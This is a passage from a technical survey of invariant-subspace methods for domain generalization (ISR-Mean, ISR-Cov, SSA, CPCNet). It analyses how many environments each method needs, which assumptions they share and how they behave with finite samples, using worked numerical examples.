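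The number of environments follows from the joint condition. If each new environment changes the spurious covariance in at most r directions, it exposes at most r + 1 directions, with the extra one coming from the mean. Covering the spurious space therefore requires

E ≥ ⌈d_s/(r + 1)⌉ + 1.

| Directions in which the covariance changes (r) | Minimum with covariances alone, d_s = 100 | Minimum with both moments, d_s = 100 |
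|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 101 |
| 1 | 101 | 51 |
| 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the means can halve the number of environments needed when r = 1, but makes little difference when r is large. The formula is still only a lower bound. The last two of the four cases both have r = 1 and the minimum of two environments, but recovery fails in one of them because the mean and the variance change in the same feature.

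### Which assumption is weaker

Neither condition implies the other, as the first two cases show. Wang and colleagues argue for ISR-Cov because its environment complexity is O(1), meaning that the number of environments it needs does not grow with d_s. They call this "the optimal complexity any algorithm can hope for", since one environment is never enough. Another advantage of ISR-Cov is that two covariance matrices with no special structure almost always satisfy its condition, whereas d_s means can never satisfy the condition for ISR-Mean.

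O(1) requires r to grow in proportion to d_s, which is a reason not to treat it as a general saving. The single-variance model guarantees this growth by assumption. If each new environment instead affects ten directions regardless of d_s, the minimum is ⌈d_s/10⌉ + 1 environments. This is still linear in d_s, like the requirement of ISR-Mean, but about ten times smaller.

Chen and colleagues' two-environment result does not assume a single variance, but their random noise also makes the covariance change in every direction. They say the algorithm cannot be extended to other settings.

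Equal variances occur in one of the standard synthetic benchmarks that Wang and colleagues use. It gives the spurious features the same standard deviation, 0.1, in every environment, so Wang and colleagues had to create a variant with differing variances to test ISR-Cov properly.

ISR-Cov therefore needs two environments in the best case, and ⌈d_s/r⌉ + 1 is a fairer general figure. ISR-Mean makes the weaker assumption about how environments differ, but it may need more environments than can be collected.

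ISR-Mean requires d_s + 1 environments only when the mixing map is unknown. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the observed coordinates were the latent features, so the task was only to select the right ones. There were 16 spurious coordinates and, by default, four environments, far fewer than the 17 that d_s + 1 would require. Increasing the separation between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly selected features from 20%, which is chance level, to 100%. When the axes are known, a single change of environment can expose all 16 spurious coordinates because it can shift them all at once.

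### Stationary subspace analysis

Time-series researchers combined means and covariances well before ISR. *Finding Stationary Subspaces in Multivariate Time Series* (von Bünau, Meinecke and colleagues, 2009) introduced stationary subspace analysis (SSA), which assumes that the observed signal is a linear mixture of a part whose distribution stays fixed and a part whose distribution changes, and separates the two. Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) write this mixture in the same form as A z_c + B z_e in *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis*. SSA uses successive stretches of time, called epochs, in place of environments, and it has no labels.

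The standard algorithm first shifts and rescales the data so that the average epoch has mean zero and covariance I. It then searches for a projection onto perpendicular unit directions that minimizes

Σ_i ( −log det Σ̂_i + ‖μ̂_i‖² ),

where μ̂_i and Σ̂_i are the mean and covariance of the projected data in epoch i. Up to a constant factor and terms that do not affect the minimum, this is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between each epoch's Gaussian and the average one. Applied to a single class of labelled data, with environments as epochs, the same objective would look for invariant features using both moments.

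Blythe and colleagues also explain that such a method can recover the stationary sources, up to an invertible linear transformation, and the directions in which the non-stationary sources move the data. It cannot recover the directions in which the stationary sources move the data, and neither can ISR.

SSA uses a weaker test than ISR-Cov. It requires only that the covariance within the projected data match across epochs, whereas ISR-Cov also requires the projected features to keep the same covariance with everything outside the projection. SSA therefore accepts the right features even when the covariance between stationary and non-stationary sources changes, as Blythe and colleagues observed in data from industrial fault monitoring. Such a change removes the invariant directions from the kernel that ISR-Cov looks for.

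SSA's weaker test also accepts more spurious features as invariant. In the earlier example, where one spurious variance rises from 1 to 4 and the other falls from 4 to 1, ISR-Cov removes z_e1 + z_e2, but SSA cannot distinguish this sum from an invariant feature if the sum's mean is stable too.

SSA consequently needs more environments in general. Király, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, count the equations that a shared direction must satisfy. Each data set after the first adds one linear equation, because the means must match, and one quadratic equation, because the variances must match. In the notation used here, they prove that

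E ≥ (d_s + 1)/2 + 1

data sets are enough if the moments are otherwise generic, meaning that they satisfy no special algebraic relations. For d_s = 100 this gives 52, close to the minimum of 51 for the joint condition with r = 1.

In *Fano Schemes of Generic Intersections and Machine Learning* (2013), Király and Larsen sharpen the count. Their exact criterion for generic covariance differences is E − 1 > 2d_s/(d_c + 1), which gives 35 data sets when d_s = 100 and d_c = 5. (Their final theorem has d_c in the denominator instead of d_c + 1, which gives 41 and does not match the criterion they derive it from.)

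This sharper count does not apply to ISR's model, where the covariance between invariant and spurious features never changes. Every covariance difference therefore maps the invariant directions to zero, so these differences are not generic. A single spurious feature with a stable mean and variance could replace an invariant feature, no matter how large d_c is. Ruling out every such feature by matching means and variances generally takes about d_s/2 environments beyond the first.

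The single-variance assumption also removes this difficulty, because a change in σ_e² changes the variance of every spurious feature. Király and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, where two covariance matrices give the same variance along some direction unless their difference is definite, meaning that its eigenvalues are all positive or all negative. (The paper uses the word "indefinite", which is the reverse of the correct condition.) With a single spurious variance, even SSA's weaker test therefore succeeds with two environments.

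Having enough data sets to determine the answer does not guarantee an efficient way to compute it. Minimizing the mismatch between variances is a non-convex problem, and the search can stop at a local minimum. Király and colleagues instead treat each matching condition as a polynomial and combine the polynomials until one factors into linear terms, from which they can read off part of the solution. The basic version of their algorithm, which uses only covariances, needs

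E − 1 ≥ d(d + 1)/2 − d_c(d_c + 1)/2,

where d is the number of observed coordinates. With d = 10 and d_c = 5, that means 41 data sets, although four are enough to determine the answer from both moments. They sketch a refinement that reduces the number of polynomials needed to the order of d.

Before ISR, SSA researchers had also explored a simpler method based on eigenvectors. In *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019) studied signals with mean zero, where only the covariance can change. They characterized the stationary subspace through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of certain symmetric matrices, which avoids the computationally intensive optimization, and derived statistical tests for the subspace's dimension.

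### Common principal components

Another way to compare covariances is to look for shared axes. Common principal component analysis assumes that the covariance matrix in environment e has the form βΛ_eβᵀ, where the orthogonal matrix β is shared by all environments and the diagonal matrix Λ_e is specific to each one. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) builds this into a neural network called CPCNet (CPCANet in an earlier version).

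Environments can share an axis without having the same distribution along it. Every entry of Λ_e may change between environments, so a common component can be entirely spurious. If the mixing map is orthonormal, ISR's model has common components, and the invariant ones are those whose variance stays constant. A general mixing map breaks the assumption of common components. In environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the positive-class covariance matrices do not commute (multiplying them in the opposite order gives a different result), so they have no common set of perpendicular eigenvectors. ISR-Cov still works there because it uses only the difference between the two matrices.

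CPCNet computes each environment's covariance without separating the classes, and uses the coordinates along the shared axes to rescale and shift the network's features. It does not try to isolate the components with constant variance. Chen and Seghouane prove nothing about how many environments CPCNet needs to remove spurious features, so it has no guarantees comparable to those for ISR.

CPCNet's measured gains are small. Using ResNet-50, a standard image network, it averaged 69.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for ERM. On the wildlife-camera benchmark TerraIncognita, it did worse than ERM, at 47.4% compared with 49.0%. Chen and Seghouane describe the improvements over existing methods as "relatively modest in some settings".

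CPCNet also estimates covariances in 256 dimensions from batches of 32 images per environment, so each estimated matrix has rank at most 31. To avoid this problem, *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) introduces a variant that learns the shared axes directly from the spread of the projected data. The variant averaged 69.2% on the same benchmarks.

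## Assumptions that both methods share

Both methods make assumptions about the invariant features, the class proportions and other parts of the Gaussian model, in addition to the previous sections' conditions on how the spurious features vary. Violating one of these assumptions often harms only one method, because ISR-Mean does not use covariances and ISR-Cov does not use means. The table applies when the spurious features meet each method's own condition.

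| What changes between environments | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of z_c given the label | fails | recovers z_c |
| Variance of z_c given the label | recovers z_c | fails |
| Covariance between z_c and z_e given the label | recovers z_c | fails |
| Scale on which z_c enters the data | fails | fails |
| Class proportions | recovers z_c | recovers z_c |

### When the invariant features move

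In the derivation of ISR-Mean, Aμ_c cancels from the difference between two class means. If μ_c depends on the environment, the term A(μ_c(e) − μ_c(e')) remains, and the method treats this difference as spurious.

Suppose that, in the running example, the mean of z_c is 2 instead of 1 in environment 3 and nothing else changes. The positive-class means of x become (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The only direction perpendicular to their differences is (1, 1, 1), so ISR-Mean keeps the feature 2z_c + z_e1 + z_e2. In a new environment where z_c again has mean 1 and the spurious features have mean (−2, −2) and variance 1, ISR-Mean's accuracy is 20.7%. Counting zero eigenvalues does not detect the problem, because there is exactly one, as expected.

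A fourth environment with spurious mean (−2, 0) would reveal the problem, because the class means would then vary across environments in every direction. The algorithm would still return the direction in which they vary least, which is close to z_c only if the means of the spurious features vary more than the mean of z_c.

ISR-Cov is unaffected because the class covariances have not changed. It still compares environments 1 and 2, keeps x_1, and predicts from the sign of z_c.

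If the mean of z_c stays at 1 but its variance rises from 1 to 4 in environment 2, alongside the spurious variance, ISR-Mean still recovers z_c from the three class means. ISR-Cov uses the difference between the first two covariances, which is −3(AAᵀ + BBᵀ) and has eigenvalues −1.15, −3 and −7.85. The eigenvector for −1.15 gives a feature that mixes z_c and z_e1. After ERM on environments 1 and 2, the score is proportional to −z_c + 1.62z_e1, so the invariant feature z_c has the wrong sign. In environment 3, where z_e1 carries no information about the label, the classifier's accuracy is 30%.

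Combining the two tests doesn't help here. A direction has to pass both, so the combined method rejects z_c if either its mean or its variance changes.

Adding environments also gives a useful feature more chances to violate invariance. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that requiring invariance across more domains steadily shrinks the invariant subspace and can discard predictive information that only some domains share. With exact moments, ISR-Mean excludes z_c from the stable directions if its class mean differs in even one environment.

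### Which conditional distribution stays fixed

ISR requires the distribution of z_c given the label to stay fixed. IRM requires only the rule for predicting the label from z_c to stay fixed, which for a two-class label means the label's distribution given z_c. If the class proportions are also fixed, ISR's assumption implies IRM's by Bayes' rule, but the converse does not hold.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a feature supports the same prediction rule in every environment, but its distribution within each class can change. A discrete feature determines a binary label, apart from random flips at a fixed rate, and only the feature's own distribution changes between environments. For almost every pair of such distributions, a method that matches feature distributions within each class rejects this feature and every other informative representation of it.

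*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes invariance of the label's distribution given the features as a prominent idea in the field, and treats IRM as a proxy for it. According to the paper, IRM's constraint only makes the environments agree on where the probability of the positive label equals one half. This is correct when the loss counts errors, but with logistic loss and an unrestricted classifier, the constraint makes the environments agree on the label's whole conditional distribution.

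The difference matters most when z_c causes the label. Suppose z_c follows N(m, 1) and the label is +1 exactly when z_c is positive. The average m is −1 in some environments and 1 in others, as might happen if z_c were a risk factor more common in some populations. The rule "positive when z_c > 0" never makes a mistake, but the class distributions move:

| Average of z_c | Positive-class mean of z_c | Positive-class variance of z_c |
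|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.63 |

Suppose the data also contain one spurious feature z_e ~ N(yμ_e, 1), and the learner observes x = (z_c, z_e) in four training environments, which pair each of the two values of m with μ_e = 0.8 and μ_e = 1.2. The class means have variance 0.145 along z_c and 0.04 along z_e. Because the class means vary less along z_e, ISR-Mean keeps z_e and discards z_c, even though z_c predicts the label perfectly. The resulting classifier is right 78.8% of the time in training environments with μ_e = 0.8, 88.5% in those with μ_e = 1.2, and 15.9% in a new environment with μ_e = −1.

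ISR-Cov fails too, because selecting examples with a positive label also changes the variance of z_c. The spurious variance is constant here, so ISR-Cov keeps z_e whenever it compares environments with different values of m.

It can survive other shifts in a cause. Suppose z_c follows N(1 + δ, 1) in the positive class and N(−1 + δ, 1) in the negative class, and the log-odds of the positive class are 2δ. The log-odds of the label given z_c are then

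2(z_c − δ) + 2δ = 2z_c,

whatever δ is. A change in δ moves both class means and leaves both class variances alone, so ISR-Mean fails while ISR-Cov recovers z_c and the correct classifier.

A causal arrow from z_c to y is not a problem in itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the causation in their model can be read in either direction, since the log-odds of y are linear in z_c. One of the synthetic benchmarks Wang and colleagues use sets the label from z_c. Its invariant features form two clusters at fixed positions, one for each class. The share of examples in each cluster varies by environment, but the distribution within each class stays the same, which is all that ISR requires of these features.

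Both premises fail if the rule that links z_c to the label changes with the environment. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Chaos Is a LADDER*. They fit a separate classifier in each training environment and average the classifiers, with weights that depend on how closely each environment's style features resemble those of the target. In a version of their model where the rule changes linearly with the environment, they prove that no classifier that adds fixed contributions from causal and style features can match the best rule on average, because the weights on the causal features have to change.

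This approach uses spurious features to choose a classifier rather than discarding them. Unlike ISR, it needs unlabelled examples from the target environment at prediction time. Its guarantee also assumes that similar styles imply similar rules, and part of the error bound vanishes only as the number of training environments grows without limit.

### Independence given the label

ISR-Mean can recover z_c even if z_c and z_e are correlated given the label, because a correlation between features does not change their means. The correlation does not affect the final classifier either, because the classifier depends only on the distribution of z_c given the label.

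ISR-Cov is more sensitive. Let K_e be the matrix of covariances between invariant and spurious features in environment e, given the label. The difference between two class covariances is

ΔΣ = A(K_1 − K_2)Bᵀ + B(K_1 − K_2)ᵀAᵀ + B(S_1 − S_2)Bᵀ.

The first two terms remain unless the covariance between the invariant and spurious features is constant. A constant non-zero correlation is not enough, because the covariance then changes with the spurious variance. For a direction v perpendicular to every column of B, ΔΣv equals B(K_1 − K_2)ᵀAᵀv, which is generally not zero.

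Suppose z_c and z_e1 have covariance 0.5 in environment 1 of the running example and 0 in environment 2. The eigenvalue nearest zero is now 0.118, and its eigenvector gives a feature proportional to z_c + 0.19z_e1. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, 0), variance 1 and no correlation, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 72.8%. The spurious mean is unbounded, so even this small weight on z_e1 can push accuracy below 50%, which happens once the mean of z_e1 is below −5.24.

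Independence given the label does not imply independence in the data as a whole. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Norman and Meir (2025) propose principal invariant component analysis (PICA), a method related to ISR-Cov that does not use labels. PICA centres the data in each environment, subtracts one environment's overall covariance from the other's, and looks for the directions of greatest variance in the kernel of the difference. In their model, the invariant features are independent of the environmental ones and have the same distribution in every environment.

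ISR's classification model violates that assumption because the label influences both groups of features. Across both classes in an environment, the covariance between z_c and z_e is 4η(1 − η)μ_cμ_eᵀ, which changes whenever μ_e does. PICA would therefore generally lose the invariant direction in ISR's model unless we applied it within one class. Norman and Meir also state that a direction with equal variance in two environments must lie in the kernel. This is true in their test, where a single environmental feature has variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other, but not when some variances rise and others fall between environments.

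### The mixing map

**Injectivity.** Both methods assume that the map from the latent features to the observed data x is injective. If x = (z_c + z_e1, z_e2), no method can recover z_c, because z_c and z_e1 appear only as a sum. Given the three environments of the running example, ISR-Mean finds no zero eigenvalue and returns z_c + z_e1 + z_e2, which is 4.2% accurate at spurious mean (−2, −2) and variance 1.

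Recovery does not require full injectivity, however. It is enough that some linear map recovers z_c from x, and Arjovsky and colleagues assume only this in their guarantee for regression. Two spurious features that always appear in the same combination don't prevent recovery, because the method removes that combination anyway.

Redundant coordinates can also leave ISR-Mean with no information. If a fourth coordinate copies x_1, the direction (1, 0, 0, −1) has zero variance across the class means and is perpendicular to every spurious direction, so ISR-Mean could keep it even though its inner product with x is always zero. Removing directions in which the data do not vary solves this problem, and Wang and colleagues reduce the dimension of network features before applying ISR.

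**A constant map.** A change in the map can be equivalent to a failure already described. If a new camera doubles the contribution of z_c to every coordinate, the apparent mean and variance of z_c both change, so both methods fail. If z_c instead starts to contribute to a coordinate that already carries a spurious feature, only ISR-Cov fails.

For example, suppose A changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) in environment 2. The first coordinate of the class means is still 1 in every environment, so ISR-Mean keeps x_1. But the covariance difference between environments 1 and 2 no longer has a zero eigenvalue, because the change in A acts like a new correlation between z_c and z_e2. Changes in B do not harm either method as long as its columns span the same space.

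**Linearity.** Neither method has a guarantee for nonlinear maps, and a simple one can reverse their choice. Take one invariant and one spurious feature, with

x = (z_c + z_e², z_e).

This map is injective, since z_e = x_2 and z_c = x_1 − x_2². Let z_c have mean 1 in the positive class, and let z_e have variance 1 and mean 0, 2 and −2 in three environments. The class means of x are then (2, 0), (6, 2) and (6, −2). They do not lie on a line, because the single spurious feature moves the data along a curve. Their variance is 3.56 along x_1 and only 2.67 along x_2, so ISR-Mean keeps x_2, which is the spurious feature.

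The class covariances now depend on the spurious mean as well. When ISR-Cov compares the environments with spurious means 0 and 2, it keeps a feature that consists mostly of x_2.

IRM can use a nonlinear featurizer, but that does not make it safe. In their Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues let the mixing map be any injective function and build a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalty while failing to generalize. The construction has three steps, shown here for a spurious variance of 1:

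1. Draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and each opposite point −μ_e, with radius √(εd_s) for some ε > 1. Together the balls contain nearly all the spurious features seen in training.
2. When z_e falls inside a ball, output only z_c.
3. When z_e falls outside every ball, output both z_c and z_e, and use the weights that ERM would give them.

At most a fraction p = exp(−d_s min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) of the training data falls outside the balls. The predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor on the data inside them. The penalty is proportional to p², up to factors that depend on ε, the dimension and the spurious means.

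Suppose the spurious mean in a new environment is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s away from every training mean and its negative. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a fraction q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(√π δ) of the data in that environment. With d_s = 100, E = 10, ε = 2 and δ = 3, about four training examples in a million reveal the predictor's reliance on spurious features, but it matches ERM on at least 99.95% of examples in the new environment. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, and one ERM classifier was reasonably good in every training environment, the predictor's error rate in the new environment exceeds 97.5% minus q.

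The theorem guarantees that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. It also does not cover ISR, which has no penalty to satisfy and uses a single linear projection for all the data.

### Gaussian data

The recovery steps do not require Gaussian distributions. A linear map transforms means and covariances by the same formulas for any distributions with finite variances, so the cancellations in both proofs still hold.

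The shape of z_c's distribution matters in the last step, when ERM fits a linear classifier. Suppose z_c follows N(0, 1) in the positive class, while half of the negative class follows N(3, 1) and half follows N(−3, 1). Either method can isolate z_c if the spurious features meet that method's condition. But if the classes are equally common, logistic regression then gives z_c a weight of zero, because both classes have the same mean, and it does no better than guessing. A rule that predicts +1 when z_c is between −1.73 and 1.73 is right 91% of the time. Fitting a more flexible classifier to the recovered features solves the problem, because they contain all the information in z_c whatever its distribution.

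Normality also guarantees that means and covariances reveal every change, since they determine a Gaussian completely. Other distributions can change without affecting either. Suppose a spurious feature takes these values in the positive class, with the signs reversed in the negative class:

| | Value for 80% of examples | Value for 20% of examples | Mean | Variance | Accuracy of its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
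| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Environment 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The feature's relation to the label visibly differs between the environments, but its class mean and class variance stay the same. If its covariances with the other features are also stable, both methods treat it as invariant, whether used separately or together. Comparing third moments would detect the change.

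### Class proportions

Both methods work within a class, so a change in η does not affect what they recover. For example, η changes across the first three environments of the synthetic benchmark that sets the label from z_c, where 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples are positive.

The final classifier does depend on η, through its bias, log(η/(1 − η)). When η differs across training environments, logistic regression on the pooled data learns the right weights and the bias for the pooled value of η.

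| Share of positives in training | Share in the new environment | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Best accuracy using z_c there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 51.3% | 93.0% |

These figures use the running example's z_c. In the second row, always predicting the negative class would give 90%, so a method can recover exactly the right feature and still produce a poor classifier. If we know the new proportions, we can correct the bias without retraining anything else.

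Methods that match the distribution of features without using labels have a worse problem. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment with 50% positives and a target with 90%. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in both makes the classifier predict each label equally often in both. If it is perfect in the source, it can be right at most 60% of the time in the target. (Their paper gives 20%, but the 50% of examples predicted positive could all be correct, as could a further 10% predicted negative.)

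### Regression

When the label is a number rather than a class, there are no class means to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced ISR-Regression in their 2023 paper, which applies the same steps as ISR-Mean to the average of each whole environment and ends with a linear regression. The model behind it reverses the causal direction:

z_c ~ N(μ_c, σ_c² I)

y = w_c · z_c + b_c

z_e = W_e z_c + b_e

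The matrix W_e and the vector b_e change with the environment, while μ_c, w_c and b_c do not. The spurious features now depend directly on the invariant ones, in a way that varies across environments. Comparing covariances would therefore fail here for the reason given earlier, but comparing means still works.

The mean of x in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e, where μ_e = W_eμ_c + b_e. Subtracting the means of two environments cancels Aμ_c, and the rest of the argument is the same as for ISR-Mean. Theorem 4 states that ISR-Regression finds the optimal invariant predictor with unlimited data and at least d_s + 1 environments, if the mixing map is injective and the vectors μ_e are affinely independent. As before, recovery requires affine spanning.

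Suppose x = (z_c, z_e), y = z_c and μ_c = 1, with z_e = 2z_c in environment 1 and z_e = 1 − z_c in environment 2. Then z_e/2 predicts the label perfectly in environment 1 but fails in environment 2. The environment means, (1, 2) and (1, 0), differ only in the second coordinate, so ISR-Regression discards that coordinate and keeps z_c.

Ordinary least squares also solves this case, because x_1 is the only linear predictor with no error in both environments. The same is true more generally, because in this model z_e adds no information about y once z_c is known. If a linear predictor gives z_e weights q, it can have no error in any environment only if W_eᵀq and b_e · q are the same in all of them. Wang and colleagues assume d_s ≤ d_c, so with two environments q must be zero if W_1 − W_2 has full rank. With unlimited data, ERM therefore finds the optimal invariant predictor from two environments,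 fewer than the d_s + 1 in Theorem 4 whenever d_s exceeds 1.

ERM did worse than ISR-Regression in simulations where the spurious features were multiplied by 50 to make the invariant features harder to learn under regularization. The gap is therefore probably due to how ERM was trained rather than to a shortage of environments.

ISR-Regression also requires the overall mean of z_c to be the same in every environment, which is a demanding condition for a cause. If one environment has older patients or larger houses than another, the method treats age or size as spurious even though its effect on the label is the same in both. Under this assumption, the average label, w_c · μ_c + b_c, must also be the same in every environment. If the averages differ, the assumption is false, but it can also be false when they are equal.

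Both non-synthetic tests of ISR-Regression fail this check by design. In one, the model predicts how far a picture of clothing has been rotated. Pictures with larger rotations tend to be redder, and Wang and colleagues define the environments by redness. In the other, the label is a law student's undergraduate grade average and the environments are the two genders, resampled so that high grades are more common in one. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance of interest. Theorem 4 does not cover either test, so it cannot explain any improvement ISR-Regression achieves on them.

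## Estimation from finite data

The ISR theorems assume exact class means and class covariances. In practice we estimate them from samples, and sampling noise changes the eigenvalues that both algorithms rely on. An invariant direction can appear to vary between environments, and a spurious direction may appear to vary only slightly more. Recovery depends on whether the weakest spurious signal is larger than the noise.

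### How noise tilts the recovered subspace

The standard tool for this comparison is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes slightly. Let T be the exact matrix and T̂ its estimate. Write ‖T̂ − T‖ for the most by which the error can stretch a unit vector, and Θ for the largest angle between the subspace we want and the one we get. Then

sin Θ ≤ 2‖T̂ − T‖ / gap,

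where the gap is the distance between the true eigenvalues of the directions we keep and those of the directions we discard. In ISR the kept eigenvalues are truly zero, so the gap is the smallest absolute value among the others. The sine of the angle is therefore at most twice the noise divided by the weakest spurious signal. Once the noise exceeds half the signal, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

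The usual form of the Davis–Kahan theorem relies on a gap between true and estimated eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs a gap only between true eigenvalues. They bound the combined size of all the angles, and *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) quotes the form for the largest angle. The bound can't be improved much in general, since Yu and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where the true sine is half the bound.

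The bound has a short proof in the case that ISR needs. The kernel of T has dimension d_c, and T̂ maps each unit vector in it to a vector of length at most ‖T̂ − T‖. The recovered subspace is spanned by the d_c directions that T̂ stretches least, so the same limit holds there, and any unit vector v̂ in it satisfies ‖T̂v̂‖ ≤ ‖T̂ − T‖. By the triangle inequality, ‖Tv̂‖ ≤ 2‖T̂ − T‖. If v̂ makes an angle θ with the true kernel, then ‖Tv̂‖ ≥ σ sin θ, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of T. Therefore sin θ ≤ 2‖T̂ − T‖/σ.

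This argument does not require T to be symmetric. For ISR-Cov, T is ΔΣ, whose singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For ISR-Mean, T can be the matrix M whose rows are the centred class means, because the eigenvectors of C are the singular vectors of M. Yu and colleagues also have a theorem for singular vectors, but its bound is weaker here because it grows with the largest singular value.

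The check that counts zero eigenvalues also fails under noise. When E ≤ d, the estimated class means almost always vary in exactly E − 1 directions, regardless of the true means. If the three spurious means in the running example lie on a line, the exact matrix C has two zero eigenvalues, which reveals the problem. The estimated matrix has only one, just as in a successful case, and the direction of its eigenvector is determined by sampling noise alone.

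ISR-Cov has a similar difficulty in its second step, which requires two environments whose covariance matrices differ. Matrices estimated from finite data always differ, so environments 1 and 3 of the running example would meet this requirement, even though their spurious variances are equal and their estimated covariances differ only because of noise.

### Why d_s + 1 environments is a fragile number

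With exact means, ISR-Mean works with d_s + 1 or more environments. The following example uses estimated means, with 1,000 spurious features, one invariant feature and an orthonormal mixing map. Every latent feature has variance 1 within a class, each environment's spurious mean is drawn independently from N(0, I), and each environment has 5,000 positive examples. The figures that follow are order-of-magnitude calculations.

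The weakest spurious signal is the smallest variance of the true class means along any spurious direction. It equals s²/E, where s is the smallest non-zero singular value of M. Centring E independent Gaussian vectors leaves the equivalent of E − 1 independent vectors, so with 1,001 environments the non-zero singular values of M behave like those of a square Gaussian matrix with 1,000 rows.

Square random matrices are close to singular. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, describe a theorem of Alan Edelman for an m × m matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. As m grows, the probability that the smallest singular value is at most ε/√m approaches

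1 − exp(−ε − ε²/2).

The median is therefore about 0.54/√m, and fewer than 2% of such matrices have a smallest singular value above 2/√m. Since m = d_s, s² is of order 1/d_s, and dividing by E gives a weakest signal of order 1/d_s². The smallest singular value is small because each row lies close to the hyperplane spanned by the others. When m = 1000, for example, each row is about 32 long but only about 1 away from the hyperplane spanned by the other 999.

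Extra environments make the matrix taller than it is wide. For a Gaussian matrix with N rows and m columns, Rudelson and Vershynin give √N − √m as a lower bound on the average smallest singular value. With 2,000 environments, the bound is √1999 − √1000 ≈ 13.

| | 1,001 environments | 2,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest non-zero singular value of M | about 0.03 | about 13 |
| Weakest spurious signal (variance of the true class means) | about 10⁻⁶ | about 0.086 |
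| Variance that noise adds in each direction (1/5,000) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Signal divided by noise | about 1/200 | about 430 |

The problem also arises when the means are not Gaussian. In *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix*, Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) proved a lower bound of order √N − √(m − 1) on the smallest singular value when the entries are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The chance that the singular value is below a small fraction ε of that size is at most about (Cε) to the power N − m + 1, for some constant C, plus an exponentially small term. In the notation used here, the exponent is E − d_s. It equals 1 at the minimum number of environments and rises by 1 with each further environment, so unusually weak signals quickly become rare. A companion paper, *The least singular value of a random square matrix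 is O(n^{-1/2})* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008), proves the matching upper bound for square matrices. We should therefore expect near-singularity at d_s + 1 environments, not just in the worst case.

### What the noise does to the classifier

The signal is 200 times weaker than the noise only in the weakest of 1,000 directions. The effect on the classifier depends on the feature that ISR-Mean keeps, which can be written as a z_c + b · z_e, where b should be zero. This feature's true class mean should not vary between environments, but the estimated means of z_c vary slightly because of noise. ISR-Mean selects the feature whose estimated mean varies least, so it chooses b to cancel that noise. In effect, it fits a regression of the noise on the spurious means, with d_s coefficients and E − 1 independent observations. At E = d_s + 1 there are as many coefficients as observations, so the regression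 fits the noise perfectly.

For Gaussian means, the theory of regression gives the size of the unwanted part:

‖b‖ / |a| ≈ √( d_s / (n(E − d_s)) ),

where n is the number of positive examples per environment. When E − d_s is 1, the result varies greatly from one draw to the next. Its median is about one and a half times the formula's value, and one draw in ten exceeds eight times that value.

The last column below takes μ_c = 1 and averages over new environments whose spurious means come from the same N(0, I) distribution.

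| Environments | Typical ‖b‖/\|a\| | Average accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.66 | 77% |
| 1,011 | 0.14 | 83.7% |
| 1,101 | 0.045 | 84.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 84.1% |

Adding ten environments, an increase of 1%, removes most of the damage. The Davis–Kahan argument covers the worst possible noise, so with 2,000 environments it allows a sine of up to 0.16, about 12 times the typical value.

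Adding environments also helps far more than adding examples. With 1,001 environments, bringing the typical ratio down to 0.1 takes about 220,000 positive examples per environment, or 220 million in all. With 2,000 environments, 100 examples per environment are enough, or 200,000 in all.

These averages assume that new spurious means resemble the old ones. Because the model puts no limit on the spurious mean, ISR with finite data cannot guarantee equal accuracy in every environment. It can only limit how fast accuracy falls as the spurious means move.

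The problem does not show up in small simulations. Wang and colleagues test the d_s + 1 threshold on a benchmark with five spurious features, 10,000 examples per environment and a within-class standard deviation of only 0.1. With six environments, the same calculation gives a typical unwanted part of about 0.004, which is too small to notice in a plot of test error.

In regression simulations with at least as many spurious features as invariant ones, Wang and colleagues found that ISR-Regression could have difficulty matching the oracle at exactly d_s + 1 environments. They suggest that the larger scale and noise of the spurious coordinates may be responsible. Another possible cause is a nearly singular matrix of means, which would produce the same pattern and also explain why the difficulty appears at that number of environments.

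### Small differences in variance

ISR-Cov avoids the near-singular matrix of means, but it has to detect a difference between two estimated covariances. One example has ten observed coordinates, five invariant and five spurious features, an orthonormal mixing map and 5,000 positive examples per environment. Every variance is 1, except that the spurious variance is 1.05 in the second environment. The non-zero eigenvalues of ΔΣ are then −0.05, so ISR-Cov has to detect a signal of size 0.05.

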